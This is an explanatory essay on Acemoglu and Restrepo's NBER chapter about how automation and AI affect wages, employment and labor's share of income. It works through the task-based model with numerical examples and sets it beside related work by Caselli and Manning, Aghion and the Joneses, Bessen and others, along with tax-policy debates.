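# Acemoglu and Restrepo's "Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and Work"

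## What did the chapter set out to explain, and why did it treat AI as automation?

*Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and Work* is a book chapter by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo about what happens to wages, employment and the labor share (the part of national income that workers receive) when machines take over work that people used to do. They circulated it as a working paper in January 2018. It came out in 2019 as chapter 8, pages 197 to 236, of *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, which Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb edited for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). The chapter contains no new data. Acemoglu and Restrepo summarize a theory from their earlier papers and use it to ask when automation lowers wages, what can offset the fall, and why the adjustment may be slow and wasteful.

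### From a Toronto conference to chapter 8

Acemoglu, a professor at MIT and co-author of *Why Nations Fail*, shared the 2024 Nobel memorial prize in economics with Simon Johnson and James Robinson for work on how institutions shape prosperity. Restrepo earned his doctorate at MIT, taught at Boston University when the chapter appeared, and later moved to Yale. Gans writes in *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?* that the cornerstone of 30 years of Acemoglu's work is the idea that the direction of technology is a choice.

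The volume grew out of the NBER's first conference on the economics of AI, which its editors, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, organized in Toronto on 13 and 14 September 2017. In their *Introduction*, they recall that economists had written little about AI by then, and that the existing work drew on older technologies such as factory robots. Their invitation letter asked participants to imagine what research might have gained if leading economists had met to plan it in 1995, when the internet was about to transform whole industries. The editors wanted about 30 economists to do this for AI by setting a research agenda for the next 20 years. Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Ruslan Salakhutdinov, all prominent AI researchers, came to explain what the technology could do and what they expected of it, and the organizers left everyone free to speculate.

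Acemoglu and Restrepo are not on the programme for NBER's 2017 *Economics of Artificial Intelligence* conference. The editors say they added a few papers that had not been presented in Toronto, and chapter 8 was probably one of them. The editors placed it in the part of the book on growth, jobs and inequality.

### The false dichotomy

Acemoglu and Restrepo begin by arguing that the debate over AI and work rests on a false dichotomy. Alarmists expect AI and robots to end human work. Many economists reply that past breakthroughs eventually raised the demand for labor and wages, so there is no reason to worry this time.

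The same volume contains something close to each position. Patrick Francois, who commented on another paper at the conference, wrote that many of the discussions there returned to the possibility that there might be nothing people do better than machines, and that the scientists' views on this were compelling. Manuel Trajtenberg's chapter starts instead from the observation that dismal prophecies about technology have rarely come true, though he worried a good deal about the people who lose from technological change.

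The economists who were not worried could point to a long history of false alarms. In *Automation and Unemployment*, Nakamura and Zeira (2018) trace the fear of machines from the Luddites, the English artisans who resisted textile mills in 1811–1817, to a *New York Times* article of February 1928. In that article, Evan Clark warned that machines were driving men out of the factory and into unemployment, at a time when the American unemployment rate was 4.2 percent.

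Even if wages rose after the power loom and the tractor, nobody can tell whether they will rise next time without knowing why they rose before. The alarmists' account is also incomplete, because they count the work that machines will take over but ignore how cheaper production affects demand for everybody else's work. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore look for the separate forces through which a technology lowers or raises labor demand. Either side of the old debate can be right, depending on the relative size of those forces.

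This commits Acemoglu and Restrepo to the claim that a technology can make an economy more productive and still reduce every worker's wage, which many of their colleagues would have resisted. They wrote that this possibility was "often downplayed or ignored", and Harvard Business Review's *AI Is Making Economists Rethink the Story of Automation* later quoted those words as a sign that economists were changing their minds.

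### Tasks, and what the usual formula leaves out

The chapter's unit of analysis is the task, a single piece of work needed to produce something. Acemoglu and Restrepo use cloth as an example. Making it involves producing the fiber, spinning it into yarn, weaving or knitting the yarn into fabric, cleaning and bleaching the fabric, dyeing or printing it, and finishing it, as well as tasks such as design, planning, marketing, transport and retail. Each task can be done by people, machines, or both together. At the start of the British Industrial Revolution, people did most of these tasks by hand, and many of the period's famous inventions mechanized just two, spinning and weaving. In the chapter, automation means an expansion of the set of tasks that machines can do.

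A task is smaller than a job. Nakamura and Zeira give the case of a taxi driver, who drives the car but also deals with passengers and collects fares. A self-driving car takes over only the driving, and yet the driver may lose the whole job. (In their own model they treat task and job as the same thing, for simplicity.)

Economists usually described technology differently, with a production function, a formula that gives the output obtainable from given amounts of labor and capital. It commonly has the form $F(AL, BK)$, where $L$ is labor, $K$ is capital, and $A$ and $B$ measure how productive each is. Technology enters only through $A$ and $B$. Economists call an increase in either one factor-augmenting progress, because raising $A$ has the same effect as adding workers and raising $B$ has the same effect as adding machines.

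It seems natural to represent automation as a rise in $B$. Take the simplest common version of the formula, with labor earning two-thirds of income:

$$Y = (AL)^{2/3}(BK)^{1/3}$$

If machines become twice as productive while the numbers of workers and machines stay the same, output rises by a factor of $2^{1/3}$, or about 26 percent. The wage also rises by 26 percent, and labor still earns two-thirds of income. These figures depend on the formula. The labor share falls in versions where machines substitute more easily for people, but the wage never does. With two factors and constant returns to scale (twice the inputs give twice the output), more effective capital always raises the amount an additional worker adds to output. Modeling automation as a rise in $B$ therefore assumes that it cannot lower wages.

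A rise in $A$ can lower the wage. If each worker counts for two, the economy has in effect twice as much labor sharing the same machines. But the wage falls only if the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms can swap capital for labor, is smaller than capital's share of income. That share is one-third in the example above, and most estimates of the elasticity are higher. The fall also disappears in the long run, once firms have installed more machines. A rise in $A$ is also a poor description of automation, because a power loom did the weaving itself rather than turning one weaver into several.

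The formula cannot represent a machine taking over a worker's task, but a task model can. In its simplest version, the exponents (two-thirds and one-third above) depend on how many tasks are done by people and how many by machines. Automation lowers labor's exponent and raises capital's, which no change in $A$ or $B$ can do in that version. This shift causes the displacement effect, the fall in labor demand when workers lose tasks to machines.

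### Where the framework came from

Most of the chapter's framework came from earlier work. Nakamura and Zeira date the first task-based model to a 1961 paper by David Champernowne, but the version that mattered for later work was Zeira (1998), in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*. Joseph Zeira studied innovations that save labor but require more capital, and showed that firms adopt them only where productivity is already high, because only there do they cost less than the labor they save. If a machine costs $30,000 a year and replaces one worker, a firm that pays its workers $50,000 will buy it, but a firm in a country where the same worker earns $10,000 will not. The gap between the rich country and the poor one therefore widens. Acemoglu and Restrepo likewise assumed that machines take over a task when they can do it and are cheaper than workers.

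Zeira's model implied that all growth can be traced to additional labor or capital, and that labor's share of income falls to zero in the long run. Zeira and Hideki Nakamura later pointed out both implications, neither of which fits the historical record. One remedy is to let new tasks for people keep appearing while machines take over old ones. Nakamura and Zeira adopted it, as did Acemoglu and Restrepo. Nakamura and Zeira find that unemployment due to automation dies away over time. Acemoglu and Restrepo do not reach this result, and Nakamura and Zeira attribute the difference to Acemoglu and Restrepo's assumption that old tasks disappear as new ones arrive. Nakamura and Zeira also assume from the outset that labor's share will not fall to zero. They call this an assumption about the future, and their proof relies heavily on it.

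Labor economists had already studied which tasks machines take over. David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued in 2003 that computers replace people in routine tasks, which follow explicit rules, and make people more productive in problem-solving and complex communication. Acemoglu and Autor generalized the idea in 2011 by separating workers' skills from the tasks production requires. In their model, workers are assigned to tasks by comparative advantage, meaning that each group does what it is relatively best at, and a machine that takes over a group's tasks can lower that group's wages. Autor's *The Labor Market Impacts of Technological Change* (2022) later divided four decades of economic thinking into four successive paradigms. The third, the "automation-reinstatement race," is a fair name for Acemoglu and Restrepo's approach. It follows models of education and of task polarization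 and precedes an era of uncertainty about AI.

The chapter builds most directly on Acemoglu and Restrepo's technical paper, *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018). In the simpler version of that paper's model, with a fixed stock of capital and technology determined outside the model, automation reduces employment and the labor share and may reduce wages, while new tasks do the reverse. In the full version, firms also decide how much to invest and which kind of innovation to pursue. Automation and the creation of new tasks can then balance, because automation makes it cheaper to produce with labor, which weakens the incentive to automate further and strengthens the incentive to invent new tasks. But if capital is cheap enough relative to labor, machines end up doing everything. The chapter keeps the tasks and the competing effects of automation and new tasks, but leaves out most of the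 model's account of innovation.

### AI as the latest machine

The chapter treats AI as the latest in a long series of machines that replace labor. Early examples include spinning and weaving machines, the cotton gin, the reaper and the threshing machine. Numerically controlled machine tools followed in the 1940s, then industrial robots that weld, paint and assemble, then office software. Acemoglu and Restrepo saw AI as replacing labor in white-collar work, as earlier machines had on farms and in factories, with programs that translate documents, prepare taxes or help diagnose disease.

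Treating AI as automation was one choice among several. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, in the volume's opening chapter, treat AI as a general purpose technology like electricity, whose benefits arrive only after firms have reorganized around it. The editors' chapter treats it as a drop in the cost of prediction, and Iain Cockburn, Rebecca Henderson and Scott Stern consider it as a new method of invention. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones also model AI as the latest form of automation, though their main question is economic growth. The choice suits a chapter about the demand for labor, which has to explain whether workers keep their tasks. But it leaves out a distinction Trajtenberg draws between innovations that enhance human abilities and innovations that replace people. AI can be either, and once it counts as automation, it can help workers only indirectly,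 through lower costs or through the new tasks that appear alongside it.

Acemoglu and Restrepo also saw the commercial AI of 2018 as built for clearly delineated tasks, and they held that complex reasoning, judgment and abstract problem-solving were still beyond automation. If that is right, AI resembles the loom in that it takes over some tasks and leaves people with a clear advantage in others. The comparison with earlier machines depends heavily on this view, which is a premise about the technology of the day rather than a result of the model. Advances in AI have since made the premise largely outdated.

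### How the editors read it

The first published response came from the volume's own introduction, where Agrawal and colleagues separate three things that people call AI. The first is machine learning, a statistical tool for prediction, which is what most of the contributors had in mind. The second is artificial general intelligence, a machine that would equal or exceed human intelligence. The third is automation, and they place chapter 8 in this category while noting that automation is a possible consequence of AI and not AI itself. The distinction is fair, since a firm can automate without AI, as textile mills did, and can use AI without taking a task from anyone. But it does little to weaken the chapter, because Acemoglu and Restrepo wanted to know what happens to workers when AI does replace them.

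The argument of chapter 8 is entirely theoretical. The editors also write that Acemoglu and Restrepo use data on factory robots to explore the effects of AI, but that describes a separate study, which the chapter only cites. In that study, the pair had estimated the effect of industrial robots on American jobs and wages.

Their summary of the conclusion is more debatable. They call the long-run message optimistic because new tasks can restore the demand for labor, though they add that the adjustment may be costly and that workers will need new skills. Acemoglu and Restrepo do argue in the chapter that new tasks can have this effect, which they call the reinstatement effect. But they do not promise that enough new tasks will arrive, and they warn that firms may automate too much at the expense of other technologies that would raise productivity. Acemoglu and Restrepo were even more pessimistic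 in a later working paper on AI and labor demand. In a passage that Somers quotes in *Are we encouraging the wrong AI?*, they wrote that the end of work was not near, but that the labor share would keep falling and labor demand would grow only feebly, with "potentially disastrous consequences" for inequality and social cohesion.

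## When does automation lower wages, and what works against that?

A reader can use Acemoglu and Restrepo's model to calculate by hand how much automation must cut costs before workers gain.

### The model

The economy makes one final good by completing tasks numbered from $N-1$ to $N$. The range always has length 1, so a stretch of 0.01 is 1 percent of all tasks. The higher a task's number, the better people are at it compared with machines. Machines can do every task up to a point $I$, the automation frontier, and only people can do the tasks above it. Firms use machines wherever they can, because the model assumes machines are cheaper there.

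Acemoglu and Restrepo also assume that firms spend the same amount on every task, even after some tasks become cheaper. (In economists' terms, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one. If the price of a task halves, firms use twice as much of it.) Labor's share of income is then the share of tasks that people do, $N-I$, and the wage is that share of output per worker:

$$W=(N-I)\,\frac{Y}{L}$$

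If $N$ is 1 and $I$ is 0.4, people do 60 percent of the tasks and receive 60 percent of income. With output per worker of \$100,000, the wage is \$60,000.

Automation moves $I$ up. That shrinks $N-I$ but raises $Y/L$, and with the numbers of workers and machines fixed, the net effect on the wage is

$$\frac{d\ln W}{dI}=-\frac{1}{N-I}+\ln\frac{c_L}{c_M}$$

Here $c_L$ is the cost of producing one unit of the frontier task with labor, which is the wage divided by a worker's output of that task. $c_M$ is the cost of producing the same unit with a machine. The negative term is the displacement effect. The logarithmic term is the productivity effect, the rise in demand for labor in the remaining tasks that occurs because automation cuts costs and raises output.

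### How much cheaper must the machine be?

If machines take over another 1 percent of all tasks, $I$ rises from 0.40 to 0.41. Workers' share of income falls from 60 to 59 percent, so displacement alone cuts the wage by 1/60, or 1.67 percent. In this version of the model, the displaced workers all move into the remaining tasks, which lowers everyone's wage.

If the machine is 10 percent cheaper than labor, firms save 10 percent on 1 percent of their spending, so output rises by only about 0.1 percent and the wage falls by about 1.56 percent, or roughly \$940 a year. If the machine costs a tenth as much as labor, output rises by about 2.30 percent and the wage rises by about 0.64 percent. The productivity effect cancels the displacement effect, leaving the wage unchanged, when labor costs about 5.3 times as much as the machine.

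A firm will replace workers with a machine that is slightly cheaper, but wages rise only if the machine costs less than about a fifth as much as the workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo call technologies between those two points "so-so" because they are good enough for firms to adopt but raise productivity little. An automated telephone menu that saves a company a few percent on its switchboard might be one. So-so technologies replace people in as many tasks as brilliant inventions would, without the large productivity gains. Mediocre machines are therefore the most likely to lower wages, contrary to the common fear of highly capable ones.

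The cost savings needed to raise wages also grow as labor's share falls. At a labor share of 30 percent, the same small step of automation raises wages only if the machine costs less than about 1/28 as much as labor. An economy that has already automated most of its work therefore needs far larger savings from new machines to keep wages from falling.

Bank tellers are the chapter's example of a strong productivity effect. Acemoglu and Restrepo cite James Bessen, who found that the number of tellers in the United States grew while cash machines spread. The machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and employed tellers there to do the work the machines could not. The productivity effect can also occur in other industries. In *Robot Arithmetic*, Caselli and Manning (2017) describe how lower costs reduce prices, leaving consumers with money to spend on other things,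 which creates jobs in the industries that provide them.

Demand for people can therefore fall in one task while rising overall. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) find that demand for labor later fell in tasks more exposed to AI, and use a model to separate this direct substitution from the shift of work elsewhere.

### More machines and better machines

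So far the number of machines has been fixed. When machines take over new tasks, more uses compete for the same stock, and in the example with a 10 percent saving their rental price rises by about 2.6 percent. That makes it profitable to build more. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this capital accumulation, and if it continues until the rental price is back where it started, the effect on the wage becomes

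$$\frac{d\ln W}{dI}=\frac{1}{N-I}\,\ln\frac{c_L}{c_M}$$

Once the stock of machines has grown by about 4.3 percent, the displacement term disappears. Owners earn the same return per machine as before, so the whole cost saving goes to labor. The saving is 0.105 percent of output and wages are 60 percent of output, so wages rise by about 0.18 percent.

| Cost of machine relative to labor | Wage change, machines fixed | Wage change, rental price constant | Labor share afterwards |
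|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −1.56% | +0.18% | 59% |
| 50% | −0.97% | +1.16% | 59% |
| 19% | 0 | +2.78% | 59% |
| 10% | +0.64% | +3.84% | 59% |

The last column does not depend on how good the machine is. With a 10 percent saving and full adjustment, output per worker rises by about 1.8 percent and the wage by about 0.18 percent. Most of the additional income pays for the additional machines.

Machines can also improve at tasks they already do. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the deepening of automation, and their example is the tractor, which replaced horse-drawn reapers in work that was already mechanized. Deepening displaces no more workers, so only the productivity effect remains. If machines become 10 percent more productive in all the tasks they already perform (40 percent of the total in the example), output and wages both rise by about 3.8 percent, even before anyone builds more machines.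 By contrast, automating another 1 percent of tasks at a 10 percent saving lowered the wage by 1.56 percent. The effect of a better machine on wages therefore depends heavily on whether it replaces a person or an older machine. Although deepening raises wages, it does not change labor's share.

### New tasks

In the model, only the creation of new tasks in which people have a comparative advantage raises labor's share. An increase in $N$ adds a new task at the top of the range and removes an old automated one at the bottom. If $N$ rises by 0.01 while $I$ stays at 0.41, labor's share returns from 59 to 60 percent. This reinstatement effect is equal in size and opposite in sign to the displacement effect, and the new task's higher productivity also raises the wage. When new tasks arrive as fast as machines take over old ones, wages grow with output per worker and labor's share stays constant.

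Acemoglu and Restrepo believed that while machines were taking over work in textiles, metals and agriculture, new tasks were appearing in factories, engineering, repair, offices, management and finance. They also inferred from the national accounts that new tasks were important. Automation alone would have steadily reduced labor's share of national income, yet that share was fairly stable for most of the twentieth century, so something must have been raising it again.

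Another chapter in the same volume shows that this inference is weaker than it looks. But the wage loss needs testing first, because it disappeared from the example once the stock of machines could grow.

### Does the wage loss last?

Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge in the chapter that the loss disappears once capital has adjusted fully. Francesco Caselli and Alan Manning, both at the London School of Economics, showed that this holds far beyond one model. They ask what any improvement in technology does to wages, whatever tasks it affects, if output doubles when all inputs double, if markets are competitive and if the interest rate stays the same. With one good and one kind of worker, the argument takes a few lines. Total wages are what remains of output after paying for capital:

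$$wL = F(L,K,\theta)-(r+\delta)K$$

$\theta$ is the state of technology, $r$ the interest rate and $\delta$ the rate at which machines wear out. Better technology raises output $F$. It may also lead firms to install more machines, but the last machine adds only as much output as it costs, so the extra machines take nothing away from labor. This gives

$$L\,\frac{dw}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial F}{\partial\theta}-K\,\frac{dr}{d\theta}$$

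If $r$ does not change, the last term is zero and the wage must rise.

With many goods and many kinds of workers, the result is weaker, but at least one group of workers must still gain. The average wage rises if the prices of investment goods, such as machines, do not rise relative to those of consumer goods, and most data suggest that these relative prices have been falling. Some groups, even a majority of workers, can still lose badly. Everyone gains if people can move freely between occupations, because relative wages then stay fixed and all wages rise or fall together. In the abstract of the published version, *Robot arithmetic*, Caselli and Manning (2019) are slightly more cautious and say only that new technology is "unlikely" to lower the wages of all workers.

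This limits what we can conclude from Acemoglu and Restrepo's wage equation. The equation describes the period before investment has caught up, so a permanent fall in the average wage needs some additional reason. The equation still matters because Caselli and Manning compare only settled economies and do not model the transition between them, and a worker who loses a job at fifty may retire before that transition ends.

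The result also depends on labor being the scarce input. If robots required a rare mineral, the gains could go to whoever owned the mineral. If firms could build robots identical to people, labor would no longer be scarce, and wages and prices would both fall to zero once the economy settled. Caselli and Manning describe this as total abundance and admit that their method is poorly suited to studying it.

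The constant interest rate is the most doubtful condition. Digitopoly's *an old result on automation and wages* (2019) reported that Herbert Simon had already derived the general point about it in a 1965 book, *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*. Simon wrote that technological progress could lower real wages only by making capital scarce and driving interest rates sharply up. Caselli and Manning also considered this possibility, but saw no clear reason why new technology would have that effect. In a comment under the Digitopoly post, the economist Benjamin Moll said that he, Lukasz Rachel and Restrepo had a project in which the result would not hold.

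Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*, supply the missing reason. In their model people build up fortunes and sometimes lose them, so savers will provide more capital only at a higher return. The return exceeds the rate at which people discount the future by

$$r-\rho = p\,\sigma\,\alpha$$

where $\rho$ is the discount rate, $p$ is how often fortunes disappear, $\sigma$ measures how reluctant people are to let their consumption vary over time, and $\alpha$ is capital's share of income after depreciation. Automation raises $\alpha$ and hence the return, permanently. Part of the productivity gain goes to the owners of wealth, and wages can stagnate or fall even in the long run.

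Even a small lasting rise in the rental price of machines can erase the long-run wage gain from a so-so technology. In the example with a 10 percent saving, the wage ends up lower than before if the rental price rises by more than about 0.26 percent, or \$26 a year on a machine that used to rent for \$10,000. With a machine that costs a tenth as much as labor, the rental price would have to rise by nearly 6 percent. The case for expecting wages to recover is therefore strong only when machines are much cheaper than the labor they replace.

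Moll and colleagues estimate that the return on investors' wealth has risen by 0.5 to 2 percentage points since 1980. This shows that returns do change over long periods, though many things besides automation could have caused the rise. When they simulate the automation of routine jobs since 1980, real wages fall at the bottom and in the middle of the distribution. They chose the amount of automation to match the fall in labor's share, so the simulation shows how large the effect could be but does not test whether automation caused it. Liu et al. (2025) still describe the net effect of labor-saving technology as ambiguous in theory and the long-run evidence as limited.

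### Another way to keep labor's share up

Aghion, Jones and Jones show in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, the chapter after Acemoglu and Restrepo's in the NBER volume, that labor's share can hold steady without new tasks. They rely on Baumol's cost disease, William Baumol's 1967 observation that industries with fast productivity growth often shrink as a share of the economy. Farming, for example, became so productive, and food so cheap, that agriculture now accounts for a tiny part of national income.

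Aghion and colleagues' model differs from Acemoglu and Restrepo's in one assumption. It sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks below one, so cheap automated tasks are a poor replacement for expensive human ones. When the price of an automated task falls, firms use more of it but spend less on it overall, and a growing share of their spending goes to the tasks that people still do. In their simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. The share of tasks left to people approaches zero, but labor still ends up with about two-thirds of income.

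For example, suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one-half and the rental price of machines stays constant at a level where capital's share of income approaches one-third as automation spreads. Labor receives 70 percent of income when machines do 90 percent of the tasks, and 67 percent when they do 99 percent. Labor's share falls by only three percentage points, even though people lose nine-tenths of their remaining tasks, because the wage rises about 92-fold. At 2 percent growth a year, a wage increase that large would take well over two centuries.

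This result qualifies two parts of Acemoglu and Restrepo's argument. New tasks are the only thing that can raise labor's share in their model because they fixed the elasticity at one. With a lower elasticity, better machines in already automated tasks raise it too. Automation also becomes equivalent to a change in the $A$ and $B$ of the ordinary production function, though a strange one, in which labor becomes more effective and capital less so. (A given stock of machines is spread over more tasks, while the same workers concentrate on fewer.)

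Restrepo worked out one limit of this route, which Aghion and colleagues credit to him in a footnote. If automation is too fast relative to investment, machines never become plentiful enough to get cheap, and capital's share can approach 100 percent. Aghion and colleagues add that the steady outcome requires automation to be the only kind of technological progress. They concede that this is too extreme, since people also improve existing machines, such as tractors. With both kinds of progress, labor's share stays constant in their model only if automation slows down at exactly the right rate.

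A stable labor share is therefore weak evidence for new tasks, because at least two different histories could have produced it. The new occupations of the past two centuries are better evidence, since they can be counted directly. If Acemoglu and Restrepo's explanation is right, workers will need a supply of new tasks to keep their share of income in the future, whereas Aghion and colleagues' explanation requires only that some existing tasks remain essential to customers and that machines do them badly.

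### How much more will people buy?

Both models describe the whole economy. Whether a particular industry gains or loses jobs depends on how much more its customers buy when prices fall, as Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, argues in chapter 10 of the volume. Let $A$ be output per worker and $\varepsilon$ the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. If lower costs pass fully into prices, then employment $L$ changes according to

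$$\frac{d\ln L}{d\ln A}=\varepsilon-1$$

Higher productivity adds jobs in an industry if the elasticity of demand is above one and cuts them if it is below one. Bessen estimates that the elasticity for cotton cloth was 2.13 in 1810 and 0.02 in 1995. A 10 percent rise in productivity would have increased the industry's employment by about 11 percent in 1810 and reduced it by about 9 percent in 1995. For steel the estimate fell from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982, and for cars from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007. Bessen calls these figures very rough, but the declines are so large that the pattern would hold even if the estimates were considerably off.

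Bessen's explanation is that people who own one set of clothes will buy much more cloth when it gets cheaper, while people with full wardrobes will not. During the nineteenth century, output per worker in American cotton mills rose almost thirtyfold and consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the mills hired more people. Later, productivity kept rising but demand did not keep up. The number of production workers making woven cotton and synthetic cloth in America fell from over 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, although he attributes some of the later losses to trade.

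Acemoglu and Restrepo assume constant spending on every task, which sets this elasticity at exactly one. Their equation can therefore show whether the average wage falls, but not whether a cheaper product will draw workers into an industry, as happened with bank tellers, or drive them out. If AI mostly lowers the price of services that people want much more of, such as health care or legal advice, many workers may be able to stay in their industries, but they will have to move if it mostly lowers the price of things people already have enough of.

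Bessen's formula assumes that technology makes workers more productive and does not replace them entirely. He defends this assumption by pointing out that only one of the 271 occupations in the 1950 American census, elevator operator, had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. He expected AI to follow the same pattern, but only for ten or twenty years, because demand becomes saturated and because AI might later replace many more occupations completely. Once a machine can do all the work in an occupation, extra demand no longer helps the people who used to do that work, because firms can meet it with more machines.

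## Why did the authors warn of skill shortages and excessive automation?

In the model, automation helps workers only if it raises productivity a good deal, and American productivity was growing slowly when Acemoglu and Restrepo wrote the chapter. Output per hour grew by 2.7 percent a year between 1947 and 1973, but by only 1.3 percent a year between 2005 and 2015. Yet robots, software and machine learning were spreading. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggested three possible reasons for the slow growth: workers might lack the skills that new tasks require, researchers might favor automation over more valuable inventions, and firms might automate work that people could do at a lower cost to society.

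Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson offered a rival explanation in the same volume. They considered four possibilities, listed in the introduction by Agrawal and colleagues: AI might be a false hope, the statistics might miss its benefits, a few firms might be capturing the gains, or the gains might take time. They thought the last was the most likely. A firm that buys a new technology also needs new skills, processes and business models, and in the last wave of computerization these intangible investments were about ten times as large as spending on the hardware. Rebecca Henderson, who commented on their paper, agreed, but she worried as much about how society would manage the transition as about how firms would.

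If delay is the whole explanation, productivity should recover without any change of policy. It has partly recovered, with official figures putting growth at roughly 2 percent a year from late 2019 to 2025. That fits the delay explanation a little better, although a period that includes a pandemic is a poor test of either explanation. But in MIT SHASS's *Study*, a university news story from May 2026, Acemoglu called the productivity statistics "fairly pitiful" for a country with so many new patents and technologies.

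### Too few workers for the new tasks

To study skill shortages, Acemoglu and Restrepo divide workers into $L$ low-skill and $H$ high-skill workers. High-skill workers can do any task. Low-skill workers can do only the tasks below a threshold $S$, which lies between the automation frontier $I$ and the newest task $N$. Low-skill workers therefore do the tasks from $I$ to $S$ and high-skill workers those above $S$. Since income shares again equal task shares, the ratio of the two wages is

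$$\frac{W_H}{W_L}=\frac{L}{H}\cdot\frac{N-S}{S-I}$$

Automation raises $I$ and squeezes low-skill workers against a threshold they cannot cross:

$$\frac{d\ln(W_H/W_L)}{dI}=\frac{1}{S-I}$$

Suppose low-skill workers make up 60 percent of the workforce, $I$ is 0.4, $S$ is 0.7 and $N$ is 1. If output per worker is \$100,000, high-skill workers earn \$75,000 and low-skill workers earn \$50,000. If machines take over another 1 percent of all tasks, the wage gap widens by about 3 percent. If $S$ were 0.5, so that low-skill workers started with only a tenth of all tasks, the same change would widen the gap by about 10 percent.

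High-skill workers lose no tasks in either case and gain from the higher output, while low-skill workers bear the whole displacement effect. With the stock of machines fixed and $S$ at 0.7, low-skill wages rise only if the machine costs less than about 1/28 as much as low-skill labor. With $S$ at 0.5, the machine must cost less than about 1/22,000 as much, a condition no plausible machine would meet.

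A shortage of skills also makes technology less productive. Displaced workers who crowd into a few remaining tasks push down their own wages, and a machine saves little when it replaces cheap labor. If a machine can do a task for \$50, it saves half the cost when labor costs \$100, but only a sixth when crowding has already cut the labor cost to \$60. New tasks also bring less benefit, because only high-skill workers can do them, and those workers are expensive when they are scarce.

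Acemoglu and Restrepo pointed to Britain, where wages stagnated for decades during early industrialization even as machines made the country richer. They argued that the high school movement, the rapid spread of public secondary schools, was part of why the United States had an easier time when machines took over farm work in the early twentieth century. The share of young Americans who graduated from high school rose from about 9 percent in 1910 to about 50 percent in 1940. The contrast fits the model, but the British case does not show that a lack of skills held wages down, because slow investment would have done so even if every worker had been able to do every task.

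### Research that favors automation

An economy has a limited number of scientists and engineers, and those who work on automation are not inventing new tasks for people. Suppose research automates 1 percent of tasks a year and creates 1 percent of new ones, so labor's share stays constant. If some researchers move from creating tasks to automating them and the rates become 1.5 and 0.5 percent, labor's share falls by a percentage point every year. Productivity growth also slows if the additional automation brings only small gains and the missing new tasks would have been valuable.

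In *The Race between Man and Machine*, falling labor costs eventually make inventing new tasks more attractive. But inventors respond to the prices that firms pay, so if those prices understate the cost of machines or overstate the cost of workers, research will lean too far toward automation. A broad technology can also create a lot of work, as electricity did. Gans recounts Acemoglu and Johnson's argument that electricity brought many new tasks for engineers, while managers collected information and kept improving designs.

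Acemoglu and Restrepo admitted that nobody could yet say how important this misdirection of research was. Five years later, in *Harms of AI*, Acemoglu (2023) still described his arguments as theoretical and the evidence as insufficient. He thought AI could have created labor-intensive tasks or given workers tools for using more initiative, but saw firms mostly using it to automate work and monitor employees. He also suggested that people may learn judgment from the decisions they hand over to machines, and so get worse at the decisions they keep. In the chapter's model, losing one task never makes a worker less able at another.

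### When a machine costs more than it saves

A firm can profit from automation that makes society poorer. Suppose a task costs \$100 to do with labor and \$110 with a machine. A 15 percent subsidy for the machine lowers the firm's cost to \$93.50. The firm saves \$6.50 by switching, but taxpayers pay \$16.50, so society is \$10 worse off.

The same waste can occur without a subsidy. Suppose a worker earns \$120 but would produce only \$100 in the next best job. A firm will replace this worker with a machine that costs \$110. The firm gains \$10 and the worker loses \$20 by moving to the other job. Society is again \$10 worse off, because the machine uses \$110 of resources to free up labor worth \$100.

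Economists call the additional \$20 a rent, meaning pay above what the worker could get elsewhere. Unions, licensing rules or bargaining can create rents, and some employers pay more to discourage shirking. The rent is a cost to the firm, but for society it is only a transfer to the worker. Here the firm gains less than the worker loses, so economists' usual answer to worries about new technology, that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, doesn't apply. Even if the firm handed over its entire \$10, the worker would still be \$10 short, and a government program could make up the difference only by taking it from somebody else.

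### Does the tax system subsidize machines?

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo looked for the first kind of distortion in American taxes in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* Brookings' summary of their work, *Does the U.S. Tax Code Favor Automation?*, puts the effective tax rate on labor above 28.5 percent. The Tax Foundation's critical reply, *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers*, reports their estimates as about 25 percent for labor over 40 years, while the rate on equipment, software and structures fell from 15 percent in the 1990s to about 5 percent. At a labor tax of 28.5 percent, a worker receives \$71.50 of every \$100 the employer spends. Someone willing to do a job for \$75 may therefore lose it to a machine that costs \$95.

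Acemoglu and colleagues then used a model to calculate the best combination of taxes. Replacing the tax system of the 2010s with this combination would raise employment by 4.02 percent, or roughly six million jobs, and labor's share of income by 0.78 percentage points. More modest reforms would raise employment by 1.14 to 1.96 percent. With these reforms, they also recommend a tax on automation, since automating the last tasks adds little to productivity but still displaces workers. They find that cutting labor taxes would raise employment much more than the uniform cuts in capital taxes between 2000 and 2018 did.

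Brookings emphasizes reducing bonus depreciation, which lets a firm deduct much of a machine's price from its taxable income at once instead of over the machine's life. Congress let this deduction shrink from 2023 but permanently restored it in full in July 2025. At a 21 percent corporate tax and 5 percent interest, deducting a \$100,000 machine at once rather than over five years is worth about \$2,800, which is less than the 15 percent subsidy in the example. Most of the bias that Acemoglu and colleagues describe must therefore come from the tax on labor and the generally low rate on capital.

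Critics dispute whether the bias exists. *Does the Tax Code Favor Robots?* points out that the answer depends on what counts as neutral. American law favors capital compared with a pure income tax, but penalizes it compared with a consumption tax, which leaves the return on saving untaxed. Robots are also made by engineers, whose wages the government taxes too, often at higher rates than the wages of the workers at risk. This second objection is more damaging, because a tax on wages then raises the price of the machine as well as the worker. Some of the problem remains whichever tax system one calls neutral, because a displaced worker who stops working is a loss to society that the firm does not pay for.

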